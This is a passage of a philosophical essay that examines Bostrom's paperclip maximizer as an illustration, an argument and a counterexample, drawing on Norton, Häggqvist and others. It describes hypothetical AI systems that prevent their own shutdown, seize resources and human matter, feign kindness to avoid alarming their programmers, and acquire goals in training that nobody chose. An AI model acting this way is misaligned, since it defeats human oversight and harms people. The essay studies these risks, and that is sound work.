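In the first paperclip passage of 2003, Bostrom claims that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Angela Chen's September 2014 article, on the website of CSER (the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge), presents this as the purpose of the whole thought experiment. She writes that Bostrom created it to expose flaws in how we imagine superintelligence. We picture a particularly clever maths nerd, or we assume that the danger must come from a hostile organisation whose software is meant to conquer the world. Bostrom similarly told Ford that he fears a machine would pursue "very competently" an objective that differs from what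 we want, not that it would hate us for enslaving it or that a spark of consciousness would appear and make it rebel.

Orthogonality is the most important premise here. We simply suppose that the Goal premise is true, and it doesn't matter how the machine got its goal of making paperclips.

Paperclips suit this purpose because they are dull. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the website where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, explains that they were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, has little apparent danger or emotional weight. A machine that killed people to win a war would remind readers of human generals, and they might conclude that the problem was aggression.

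But the claim about motives is modest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, points out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article he edits with others, that the possible minds include nice AIs as well as ones that make paperclips. He adds that the thesis doesn't establish whether any researcher would want to build either kind. If the story illustrates only this claim, it supports the conclusion about possibility and leaves the likelihood of catastrophe open.

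The LessWrong entry goes further and presents the story as an illustration of the idea that a very powerful AI must have something close to human values, adding that "seemingly small deviations could result in losing most of the value". This may be true, but the paperclip machine is a poor example, because wanting nothing but paperclips is a huge deviation from human values. To illustrate the danger of small deviations, the story would need a machine that cared about all but one of the things people care about. Bostrom's "false utopia" of 2003, a future that looks desirable but lacks something essential, is a much better example.

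### A goal stated badly

Most journalists who retell the story use it to illustrate a different claim, that it is dangerous to give a powerful machine an instruction that doesn't say quite what you want. The 2014 factory version encourages this use. As The Register explains, we really want a modest number of factories and a more profitable paperclip business, but we tell the machine to "manufacture paperclips", and it carries on until it has used all known matter to make them.

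On this account, the Goal premise is true because someone gave the machine the goal. The story requires only a factory owner who leaves something out of the goal, without malice or any strange accident. The Pursuit premise is just as important, because a badly stated goal does little harm if the machine pursues it only weakly.

Bostrom gave Salon better examples of the same fault. If people chose a goal that seems safe, such as making humans smile, the machine might paralyse their facial muscles into a smile. Asked to make people happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, remove the parts that pleasure doesn't require, and end up "filling the universe with these vats of brain tissue". These examples count against the idea that the factory owner's mistake was to want something trivial, because happiness isn't trivial and the result is no better.

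The Register uses Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for the paperclip case, but the term fits the smiles and electrodes examples better, because the factory owner did want paperclips. He didn't limit how many the machine could make or what it could do to get them.

This account assumes that people struggle to say what they want, but that a machine will end up with exactly the goal its owner states. The second assumption is oddly optimistic about engineering. If it holds, the remedy is to state goals better, and Bostrom seems to have this in mind when he warns Ford about being "really, really careful" in specifying them. Whether engineers could install a well-stated goal is a separate question.

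### A goal nobody chose

Yudkowsky thinks the story should illustrate "inner alignment failure", which he has since said was its original lesson. In this kind of failure, people give the AI a goal other than making paperclips, perhaps a good one, but its internal processes settle on something that looks completely arbitrary to us. According to the LessWrong entry, many people instead took the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and so about "outer alignment failure", in which people fail to give the AI the right goal.

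This can happen because engineers who train an AI system don't write its goals into it directly. They give it tasks, score what it does, and adjust it so that it scores better. Many different goals could lead to good scores in training, and engineers may not be able to tell from the scores alone which one the system has acquired. The agent in Thorstad's review is a small example. It was supposed to open chests but had learned to collect keys, which nobody had told it to value.

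The best way for a superintelligence to satisfy a goal of this kind might not resemble anything people use. The LessWrong entry is therefore now titled "Squiggle Maximizer", and its machine fills the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", which are tiny, worthless arrangements of matter. The new name makes it hard to imagine that anyone ordered them. The squiggles are still an illustration, and anyone who claimed that the universe really would fill up with them, rather than with some other pointless thing, would need an argument for that too.

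Goal is again the most important premise, but it now depends on a claim about training, which changes what would count as a remedy. Suppose a company has read the factory story and writes a careful goal that limits how many paperclips to make and forbids harming anyone. That is real progress if the problem lies in how goals are stated, but if training can produce a goal that nobody chose, the goal the company wrote may never become the machine's goal.

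Bostrom recognises this danger too, though he does not usually illustrate it with paperclips. He told Ford that the aim of alignment is for our intentions to shape what a system does, "as opposed to a random, unforeseen and unwanted objective cropping up". He also described how an AI at roughly human level might modify itself to think better before it understood AI well enough to do so safely, and end up with goals that neither it nor its programmers chose.

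It is less clear that the story originally meant this. The 2003 paper mentions "a big mistake in designing its goal system", which is vague enough to cover almost anything, but it also recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. That suggests a machine whose designers write down its goal rather than one that picks up a goal in training.

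The sources also disagree about who thought of the example first. The *Paperclip maximizer* entry credits Bostrom's paper, while LessWrong credits a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list. A revision recorded on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, shows that the LessWrong entry used to trace the idea to conversations between the two men around 2003. The same revision changed the sentence about the originally intended lesson from a statement of fact to a report of what Yudkowsky has since said. His later account is good evidence of what he thinks the example ought to teach, but weaker evidence of what Bostrom meant in print. Even certainty about either man's intentions would not show that the claim about training is true.

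Yudkowsky and his co-writers at MIRI now defend that claim without relying on the story. In their August 2025 statement, they say that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". "Very likely" makes this far stronger than the claim that machine motives need not resemble ours. An illustration can help readers grasp the stronger claim, but showing that it is probable would require evidence about how training works.

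### Different goals, the same means

When Bostrom explained to Salon how the machine would pursue its goal, he hardly mentioned anything specific to paperclips. He said it would make sure that nobody switched it off, "because then there would be fewer paper clips", and so it might get rid of people right away. It would also try to get as many resources as possible, including the atoms in human bodies. The passage would read almost the same with "digits of pi" or "grains of sand counted" in place of "paper clips". The story can therefore illustrate the claim that very different goals lead to the same harmful means.

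Here Convergence is the most important premise, and the origin of the goal hardly matters. An owner may have stated the goal badly, training may have produced it, or we may simply suppose it for the example. The danger is the same as long as the goal is one of the many for which taking resources and preventing interference are useful. This claim is also the closest to what Bostrom told Ford about substituting almost any other goal.

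A story about one machine with one goal cannot illustrate very well that different goals lead to the same means, because showing this takes at least two goals. That is presumably why Bostrom's later writings list paperclips alongside pi, sand and the Riemann hypothesis. The lists still don't prove the general claim, because Bostrom chose the examples, and most of them are goals with no natural stopping point.

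Convergence also explains why the machine's behaviour might not look strange at first. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip machine can do scientific research without being curious and act kindly without being kind, as long as it predicts that doing so will lead to more paperclips for now. The owner in Bostrom's longer version would have no reason to complain during this period, so his satisfaction would be weak evidence of the machine's goal.

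Some readers take the story as a parable about corporations, which can do people great harm in pursuit of profit, even without malice. The comparison may be a good one, but corporations were not Bostrom's stated subject, since he denies in his 2003 paper that they are superintelligences.

### Whether the machine would know what we meant

The machine in Bostrom's book is indifferent to what we meant, but many people come away from the story thinking that it has misunderstood its instructions, and retellings often suggest this. Chen writes that the danger comes from an agent that "lacks common sense", and Ford put the problem to Bostrom in similar terms. The Register is inconsistent. It first describes a machine that believes it is happily helping the human race, and a few paragraphs later describes one that may realise it is not doing what we meant and be indifferent.

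The obvious objection to the idea that the machine has misunderstood us is the one the Salon reporter made, that destroying the world for paperclips "seems kind of dumb". A machine much smarter than us should be able to work out what we meant instead of taking us literally.

Bostrom had already answered this in *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make us happy, and that ends up running digital copies of our minds that relive the same minute of bliss over and over. One might object that a superintelligence would know we didn't want that. Bostrom replies that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would care about their intentions only as a means, for example because knowing what they hoped for might help it avoid alarming them.

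People often understand an intention without sharing it. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators wanted to achieve. That knowledge helps her find the loophole, and nobody would call her stupid for using it. Similarly, a machine could predict exactly how horrified we would be by a planet of paperclips and use that prediction to plan around us. LessWrong adds that turning the Earth into paperclips would be stupid for a human being, because it would sacrifice life, love and nearly everything else humans want. The machine wants none of these things, so sacrificing them would not be a loss by its own standards.

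This is a good answer to anyone who thinks understanding must lead to obedience. It relies on Orthogonality, so someone who rejects that premise will not accept it. Bostrom also shows only that a machine could understand us and not care, which is less than people sometimes assume. He needs further reasons to think that a real machine probably would not care.

A better version of the objection is about timing. If the builders must fix the goal before the machine understands much, its later understanding comes too late to help them. In 2014 Bostrom thought they would face a problem like this. Programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, then define the words in that definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. An error at any step could give the machine the wrong goal.

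Language models have made this difficulty look less serious. They learn to use words like "happiness" from huge amounts of text, without a programmer's definition, long before they are superintelligent. Builders might therefore use a system's grasp of human concepts to describe the goal they want while they can still correct the system. In 2003 Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request. The newer idea is safer in one respect, because people could ask a system not yet powerful enough to ignore them.

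Bostrom accepts that the situation has changed. In Watson's French interview, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, he says that existing systems communicate in very natural language and understand our concepts, which he counts among the ways AI has developed better than people might have feared. He also says that the alignment problem is still far from solved. These remarks are consistent, because a system can understand the concept of happiness very well and still aim at something else.

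The timing objection therefore weakens the story most as a warning about badly stated goals, since a machine that can interpret a vague request may not need a perfect definition. It weakens Yudkowsky's version less, because the request was never the problem in that version. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, still treats the problem as open. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview with him, describes the aim as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

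## The view that the story is an argument and nothing more

If the paperclip story is only an illustration, the support for the general claim has to come from somewhere else. John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, holds that any support a thought experiment offers comes from an argument within it. In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), he calls thought experiments in science "merely picturesque argumentation". On this view, the picturesque details may help to persuade people, but they add no reason to believe the conclusion.

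Norton takes most of his examples from physics, where the puzzle is how anyone could learn about the world just by imagining it, but he expects his analysis to work in other fields. Applied to Bostrom's story, his analysis implies that the six premises and the conclusion include everything in the story that bears on whether the conclusion is true.

### Norton's two theses

In a 1991 paper on Einstein, Norton defined thought experiments as arguments that suppose a hypothetical or counterfactual state of affairs and include particulars irrelevant to the generality of the conclusion. For example, people usually read Isaac Newton's spinning bucket of water as an argument for absolute space, and the argument is the same whether the bucket is wood or leather.

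Norton doesn't think every argument of this kind is a thought experiment. An accountant who works out what a client would owe if she sold her house in Leeds is reasoning about a hypothetical case, and the house's location may be irrelevant, but nobody would call the calculation a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* entry suggests that the missing feature is a "palpable element" that gives people the impression of seeing or feeling something happen. The paperclip story has this element and also meets Norton's two conditions.

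In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, Norton states his reconstruction thesis: "All thought experiments can be reconstructed as arguments based on tacit or explicit assumptions." He adds that we are justified in believing the outcome "only insofar as the reconstructed argument can justify the conclusion". He reasons that pure thought cannot produce new knowledge of the world. It can only transform what we already know, and we can trust the result only if the transformation preserves truth, or at least probably does. The only ways he knows to do this are deductive and inductive argument. He also says he has never found a thought experiment in science that he couldn't reconstruct, and that a single one would refute the thesis.

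Norton's elimination thesis, that we could do without thought experiments "without loss of demonstrative power", follows from the reconstruction thesis and the condition about irrelevant particulars. The thesis is about proof, and Norton does not extend it to teaching. The arguments that replaced thought experiments might be harder to follow. In a footnote, Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, concedes that his account leaves out understanding, though he sees no conflict between them. He notes that people in the mathematical sciences often say they don't really understand a subject until they have spent "sweaty hours" deriving results in it, even results they already know.

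Norton also makes the stronger claim that carrying out a thought experiment is just carrying out an argument, perhaps in abbreviated form and without noticing. He admits that this is partly a question for psychologists, and that a cautious person could accept only his claim about justification.

### Changing the details

Norton's condition about irrelevant particulars suggests testing any detail of a story by changing only that detail and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The detail was irrelevant if the conclusion still follows, and was part of the argument if the conclusion now needs a further premise.

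The conditional conclusion is that a superintelligence with the paperclip goal would cause a catastrophe. The same would be true if its goal were to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would turn the Earth into computers instead of paperclip factories, but it would still need matter and energy, and people still wouldn't survive. If its goal were to count as many grains of sand as possible, it would have a reason to grind up mountains to make more sand. The paperclips are therefore irrelevant, provided that we state the conclusion generally enough to cover these other goals.

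If the machine's goal is to make only enough paperclips for the office, taking over the Earth is no longer an obvious way to achieve it. Bostrom's footnote about a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips shows how the conclusion might still follow, but only with several added assumptions. The machine maximizes expected utility and is never completely certain that it has finished. Checking again has no drawback under its goal, and no other action has higher expected utility. These assumptions might not all hold for a particular machine, so "as many as possible" is part of the argument.

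The same is true of the assumption that the machine has no other goal that matters. If it also wants to leave people unharmed, the argument needs another premise to reach the catastrophe, such as that enough extra paperclips would, in its view, outweigh the harm.

Some changes are irrelevant only up to a point. The story doesn't mention whether the machine minds waiting for its paperclips. Suppose it values a paperclip made a year from now at some fraction δ of a paperclip made today, and at δ<sup>2</sup> if it has to wait two years. It is considering whether to launch a space probe t years from now. The probe will cost c paperclips' worth of material and will bring in enough for V paperclips after a further d years. By the machine's present standards, the launch is worthwhile if

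δ<sup>t+d</sup>V > δ<sup>t</sup>c, which simplifies to δ<sup>d</sup>V > c.

The launch date t has dropped out, as Bostrom points out in another footnote. An impatient machine need not lose interest in distant resources, because it also discounts the equally distant costs of getting them. The delay d remains, however, and a sufficiently impatient machine would never launch a probe. Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage investment.

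The results of the test also depend on which conclusion we are testing. Whether the machine got its goal through a programmer's mistake or from a factory owner makes no difference to the conditional conclusion, but it matters a great deal to the default conclusion. The possibility conclusion doesn't depend on the goal being to make "as many as possible", but it does depend on paperclips being worthless, because a machine whose only goal was for people to live well would not be an example of a machine with a worthless goal.

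A storyteller can also hide a relevant detail by leaving it out. Norton warns on his website that narrative conventions give people great latitude to decide what is typical and what is incidental. He blames the misuse of this latitude in one thought experiment for decades of confused science. The paperclip story leaves out other superintelligent machines. Bostrom warns in a 2012 paper that a machine which wasn't sure whether it had powerful rivals would face strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands. If we add a possible rival to the story, we need a further premise about what the machine would do.

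### The case without paperclips

The best evidence that the story is dispensable is Bostrom's own 2012 paper, which states the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in general terms and defends them without relying on the paperclip story. For orthogonality, he draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about what is good without wanting to do it.

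Bostrom then argues that orthogonality could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring beliefs that would motivate it. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom does use one imaginary person, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. The example would work equally well with Wednesday, so by the substitution test Tuesday is no more essential to the argument than paperclips are.

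At the end of the paper, Bostrom describes a machine that calculates pi, and mentions paperclips and sand only in brackets. He allows that the machine might cooperate with people as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". The 2003 story leaves out this comparison between trading for resources and taking them, so on this point the general version is a better argument than the story.

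The later philosophical debate is also about the theses. Häggström often uses the paperclip example in his reply to Müller and Cannon, but his disagreement with them about orthogonality would be the same if Bostrom had chosen another object. Gallow's and Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence don't depend on paperclips either.

Someone could accept all this and still deny that the story is an argument. A hymn can express the same doctrine as a theological treatise without being a treatise. Norton answers this kind of doubt by comparing thought experiments to a clairvoyant. If everything she said about people was in their high school yearbook, we would suspect that she had read it. Similarly, if thought experiments never justify anything that an argument could not, the simplest explanation is that they are arguments. To resist this conclusion about the paperclip story, a critic would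 have to name something about superintelligence that the story gives us reason to believe and the premises do not.

### Premises that depend on the story

When we already know how a story ends, we can always write down premises that lead to the ending, but some of them may seem plausible only because we have the story in mind. One such premise may be Pursuit, which says that the machine does whatever it expects to serve its goal best. A reader who has just pictured a tireless machine filling the Earth with paperclips may readily accept Pursuit, while a reader who first sees it in a numbered list may ask why any machine would behave like that. If so, the premise is credible because of the story, and we would lose something by eliminating the story.

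Norton has four possible replies to people who claim that thought experiments have a feature that ordinary arguments lack: thought experiments don't have it, arguments can have it too, it has no bearing on what we are justified in believing, or nobody could use it reliably. He thinks vividness has no bearing on justification. To show why, he imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor, while a shiny brass wattmeter shows surplus power. We can picture this machine in as much detail as we like, but it would violate the conservation of energy.

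The reply works quite well for Pursuit. The story may remind readers of something they already know, for instance that software can repeat a task indefinitely without getting bored. Norton allows such tacit knowledge to count as a premise, so the reconstruction can include it. But if the story only makes a relentless machine easy to imagine, it gives no reason to think that a real machine would be relentless.

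This answer also raises a problem for the story. Physicists who imagine falling objects can draw on long experience of things that fall, but nobody has experience of superintelligence, so readers have to rely on what they know about people, companies and much weaker machines. If Norton is right, imagining the paperclip machine cannot make up for this lack of evidence. The problem is less serious for the possibility conclusion, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and Norton allows that we may be able to learn logical truths by pure thought.

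Writing an argument out can also reveal a false premise hidden in a story. Norton imagines a rod cut from a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size. The rod then moves at an angle towards the slot. According to special relativity, moving objects become shorter in the direction of motion, so for an observer at rest with the slot, the rod is shorter and passes through. For an observer moving with the rod, the slot is shorter, so it seems that the rod cannot fit. In fact the rod gets through for both observers, because if the rod and slot are parallel for one observer, they are tilted relative to each other for the second. The conclusion that relativity is wrong about moving objects depends on the false premise that the two views are the same except that the rod and slot have changed places.

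Two stories with opposite conclusions can both seem convincing. Norton collects pairs of thought experiments that lead to contradictory results, and argues that at least one of each pair must contain a false premise or a bad inference. In one pair, the first thought experiment doubles a helicopter rotor's radius and halves its speed. The rotor now moves twice as much air per second at half the speed, so the lift is unchanged. Repeating this forever seems to give an infinitely large rotor that produces lift without turning. The second starts with a motionless rotor of ordinary size, which produces no lift, and doubling its size forever doesn't seem to change that. Norton concludes that endlessly doubling the moving rotor does not lead to a physically possible system.

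We can just as easily imagine a machine that gets rich by trade and leaves everyone alive as one that turns everything into paperclips. To choose between the two stories, we would need evidence about how much a machine would lose by fighting people and how valuable their work would be to it, and neither story provides that evidence.

### One text, several arguments

Another difficulty is that several reconstructions can fit the same text. The philosopher Michael Bishop used a case like this against Norton. Einstein and Niels Bohr both analysed an imaginary clock in a box, but with different assumptions about space and time, and they got different results. Bishop argued that this one thought experiment required two arguments, so thought experiments cannot be arguments. Norton replies that there were two similar thought experiments and two similar arguments. If we ignore the difference in assumptions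 to count one thought experiment, we can also ignore the corresponding premises and count one argument.

Bostrom's 2003 version of the paperclip story, his 2014 factory version and Yudkowsky's version, in which nobody chose the goal, have different premises about where the goal comes from. If the story is only an argument, it is natural to count them as three thought experiments. A critic who shows that factory owners would never give such a careless order has then refuted the factory version but not the other two.

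The reply is less convincing when readers fill the gap in a single text differently, as with Bostrom's 2003 sentence. Norton could say that each reader is following a different argument, and that we should judge each one separately. But then Bostrom's words don't determine which thought experiment a reader is carrying out.

A reader might also feel alarmed by the sentence without filling the gap. She doesn't seem to be working through an argument, even a compressed one, which counts against Norton's stronger claim about what people do when they follow a thought experiment, but not against the reconstruction thesis. If that thesis is right, she would still need a premise about why the machine would have a use for the Earth to justify her alarm.

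## The view that the story refutes a link between intelligence and good goals

On this view, the story is a counterexample to the natural hope that a machine far more intelligent than people would also be better than people, or would at least pursue something more worthwhile than making paperclips. If the hope is that every possible superintelligence would have good goals, one exception is enough to refute it, and the paperclip maximizer may be that exception.

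This is compatible with much of what Norton says, since a counterexample is a premise in a short argument. But Norton calls the particulars of a thought experiment irrelevant to the generality of its conclusion. In *A Model for Thought Experiments*, Sören Häggqvist (2009) argues that the particulars of an experiment can be relevant, because they may describe an instance of a general statement or an exception to it. He adds that people can disagree even about which particulars of a thought experiment matter.

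### The logic of a counterexample

An imagined exception refutes only some general claims. Imagining a black swan does nothing to refute the claim that all the swans in the world are white, but it might refute the claim that swans have to be white. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no actual cases to generalise about, and the claim must be about what has to be so. With I for "is superintelligent" and G for "has good goals", it is

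□∀x(Ix → Gx).

The box means "necessarily". In words, whatever is superintelligent must have good goals. The counterexample is

◇∃x(Ix ∧ ¬Gx),

where the diamond means "possibly". In words, there could be something superintelligent whose goals are not good. The two formulas contradict each other, so anyone who accepts the counterexample has to give up the general claim.

Häggqvist has a more general scheme, which also works for theories that are not about necessity. As Mulder and Muller (2023) report in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, it has three premises:

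- ◇C: the imagined situation C is possible.
- S → (C □→ W): if theory S is true, then W would be true if C were.
- C □→ ¬W: W would not be true if C were.

S is the claim that a superintelligence must have good goals, and W is the claim that the machine in the story has good goals. The conclusion is ¬S, that S is false.

What a critic must dispute depends on how C is filled in. If C is that a superintelligence exists and wants nothing but paperclips, the third premise is trivial, and a critic has to deny that C is possible. If C is only that programmers build a superintelligence and try to give it the paperclip goal, hardly anyone would call C impossible, but a critic can deny the third premise, because the machine might see that the goal is worthless and drop it. The critic has the same doubt in both cases, so the choice of C does not remove it.

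Mulder and Muller also found a gap in the scheme. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, "if C were true, W would be true" holds when W is true in the C-situations most like the actual world. It also holds automatically when no C-situation is similar enough to the actual world to count. In that case "if C were true, W would be false" holds automatically too, and the two statements no longer conflict. To make the scheme valid, Mulder and Muller add a premise that rules this out:

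(◇C ∧ (C □→ ¬W)) → ¬(C □→ W).

They find the premise plausible and cannot imagine anyone arguing against it. A critic of the paperclip story might dispute it by saying that the machine is possible but too unlike anything real to count. The claim that intelligence must bring good goals would still fail, because if the machine is possible at all, the simpler pair of formulas, which contain no "if" statements of this kind, already refutes it.

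### Filling in the story

A second difficulty is that every story leaves out details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* explains this with Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a case of this type, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but she doesn't know the time. The philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that such a description is always incomplete. The woman may also have checked her phone, in which case she does know the time. So not everyone who fits the description lacks knowledge.

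Williamson's solution was to claim only that if someone fitted the description, she would have a justified true belief without knowledge. But if the only person who actually fits it did check her phone, this weaker claim is also false, and Gettier's refutation seems to depend on an accident. The philosopher Anna-Sara Malmgren proposed a simpler premise, that someone could fit the description and have a justified true belief without knowledge. Other ways of filling in the story don't make this premise false.

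Malmgren's solution suits the paperclip story. Bostrom's 2003 text also fits a machine that loses interest in paperclips after a week, or one that secretly prefers something else, but the counterexample needs only one machine that fits the text and never acquires good goals.

The drawback is that the premise now comes very close to simply denying the theory it is meant to refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may not matter much in Gettier's case, because people had accepted the old theory of knowledge only as the best account of their judgements about earlier cases. But there are independent arguments for the idea that intelligence leads to good goals, and someone who finds them convincing will not grant that the paperclip maximizer is possible just because she can follow the story.

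### No probability follows

Even a successful counterexample doesn't show how often exceptions occur. A thorough shuffle could leave a pack of 52 cards in perfect order. That possibility refutes the claim that shuffling always mixes the cards, but the chance of it is about one in 8 × 10<sup>67</sup>. The paperclip machine could be just as improbable and still refute the claim that a superintelligence must have good goals, so the story shows at most that a superintelligence without good goals is possible.

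The conclusion that an intelligent machine could have bad goals is still useful against someone who relies on a guarantee that intelligence brings good ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the orthogonality thesis as a denial of any such guarantee, and as only one premise in an argument for catastrophe. Without the guarantee, people have to find out which goals a system is likely to have, and imagining more machines like the paperclip maximizer will not help them do that.

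### From describing the machine to its being possible

We can clearly describe things that are impossible. One example is a flat map, with every country in one piece, that needs five colours if neighbouring countries are to differ. No such map can exist, but nobody could prove this until 1976. The paperclip maximizer might also be impossible, even though we can describe it.

In her paper *Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper proposes a test for whether an imagined case is possible. We adjust our picture of the world to fit the case and follow the consequences, and if the resulting model is consistent, we can conclude that the case is possible. The test requires more than a vivid image, and a reader of Bostrom's story has followed very few of the consequences. Philosophers also disagree about how far conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible. Häggqvist notes that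 Stephen Yablo, who wrote a well-known paper on the question, has since criticised using conceivability as evidence.

Calling the paperclip machine a superintelligence may be a contradiction. A mind that was certain the Earth is six thousand years old would be bad at geology, astronomy and much of biology. It would hardly outperform people in practically every field, so it wouldn't be a superintelligence, though it's easy to describe it as one. Critics suspect that the paperclip machine has a similar defect in ethics. Bostrom's 2003 definition includes "general wisdom" among the things a superintelligence is good at, and a wise being that cares only about paperclips sounds odd. His defenders have to say that a being can give wise advice about how to live without following it.

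In his 2012 paper, Bostrom tries to loosen our expectations about minds by comparing Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem to have been very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. Yudkowsky adds that if a design for a mind takes a million bits to specify, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> designs, so a claim that at least one possible mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He admits that the argument is very generic. It also doesn't help if the property is impossible, just as having infinitely many even numbers greater than 2 doesn't make any of them prime.

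A worked-out design would be better evidence than the story. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Stuart Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical agents like AIXI and as physically possible ones. Yudkowsky likewise points to formulas for agents that can optimize whatever goal the writer of the formula chooses, whether that is paperclips or happiness.

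These formulas come much closer than the story to the consistent model that Cooper asks for, but they have limits. Yudkowsky notes that one version of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, so it could want to see paperclips but could not want them to exist. The simplest formulas also describe agents that cannot modify themselves, which leaves open whether reflection would change their goals. By early 2017, researchers had designed reflective agents with stable goals, but these agents needed roughly doubly exponential computing time. For a problem of size 10, a doubly exponential number such as 2<sup>2<sup>10</sup></sup> has 309 digits.

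The designs are therefore good evidence that the machine is logically possible but weak evidence that anyone could build it. Yudkowsky replies that a critic would have to claim that engineers can make such designs efficient for protecting sentient life but never for making paperclips. He is right that nobody has given a reason to expect this, though the lack of a reason doesn't prove the claim false.

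### The alien who pays for paperclips

Yudkowsky has a simpler example. Suppose a strange alien credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, even if none of us loved paperclips. We would estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce, then look for a plan that produced more. We would remember to eat, and we would invest in research that would help us make more later.

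An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and arrive at the same plans. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent is possible. He limits the conclusion to goals that somebody could in principle work towards. This excludes making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, which we could not do even if the alien offered to pay us.

The paperclip example is a good answer to people who think that a single-minded machine would have to be stupid. It shows that filling the Earth with factories takes ordinary intelligence about metals, markets and people, and that a machine could use all of it to pursue a worthless goal. This makes it look much easier for a machine to be intelligent without having good goals.

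But the people in the example want money for ordinary human reasons. They could think carefully, decide that paperclips don't matter, and still make them for the money. A machine that nobody pays might come to the same conclusion and then have no reason to make paperclips. Yudkowsky recognizes this problem and says that a stronger version of his thesis would be false if the unpaid agent had to be bad at reflection to miss how pointless paperclips are.

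In reply, he relies on Bostrom's 2003 argument for stable goals and compares the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. The argument works if reflection means choosing whether to change one's goals, but people sometimes change theirs without choosing to. For example, a man who comes to see that his business rival is suffering may start to care about him without deciding that caring would be good for business.

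### Moral truths that move whoever grasps them

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. To rule out the paperclip maximizer, a realist must also claim that any superintelligence would discover the moral truths and that anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them. Häggström calls this combination a tall order, but if it is true, the paperclip maximizer is impossible.

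The claim about discovery has a serious argument behind it. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. A machine capable of taking over the world would need a great deal of mathematics, which nobody can see or touch, and it would be strange if so general an intellect failed only at ethics. Humans are an encouraging precedent, because natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people have used those brains to study prime numbers and to argue against slavery.

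One argument for the claim about motivation starts with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If he really understood what the pain would be like, he would surely see that the day of the week makes no difference, and it is hard to imagine him still choosing a more painful operation because it falls on a Tuesday. Similarly, a machine that fully understood suffering might be unable to keep treating people as a source of iron.

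Not all moral realists would accept both claims. A realist may think that reasoning only makes beliefs more coherent, and that someone who starts with false beliefs can make them perfectly coherent without getting closer to the truth. In mathematics a false assumption often leads to a contradiction, but "only paperclips matter" doesn't obviously contradict anything. *Against Coercion* itself points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical laws. People who break them often know what they are doing. The realist can blame weakness of will, which a superintelligence might not have, but that doesn't explain people who understand moral rules well enough to exploit them and feel no motivation to obey them.

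Bostrom is willing to suppose, with the realist, that all fully rational agents would grasp the moral facts and act on them. He replies that an agent could still be excellent at planning and prediction while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. This protects the orthogonality thesis as he defines it. But the machine in the story outperforms people at practically everything, so the faculty it lacks would have to be one it doesn't need for that. A machine that could not follow moral reasoning at all would be worse at predicting people, and presumably worse at defeating them.

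The machine could avoid that handicap if it understood moral reasoning without being moved by it. Yudkowsky calls the view that this is impossible, because knowing what is right moves every mind that knows it, "universalist moral internalism". Philosophers who call themselves internalists usually hold a weaker view, which implies nothing about what motivates a machine: when I call an action right, part of what I claim is that it motivates me.

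Someone who holds the universal view can refuse to call the machine intelligent, or say that it doesn't truly understand what "right" means. Yudkowsky points out that this choice of words doesn't change what the machine can do. Suppose it can predict everything people will say about right and wrong, and can build a shell of solar collectors around a star. We can keep our theory of morality by deciding that this isn't true understanding, but the machine is still just as dangerous.

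For the story, this seems to me the decisive point about the realist objection. The realist still has one good option, which is to claim that a mind unmoved by moral truth would be worse at something it needs to achieve its goals, such as prediction or engineering. Showing this would be a real discovery about minds, but nobody has done so yet.

### Petersen's machine that learns its goal

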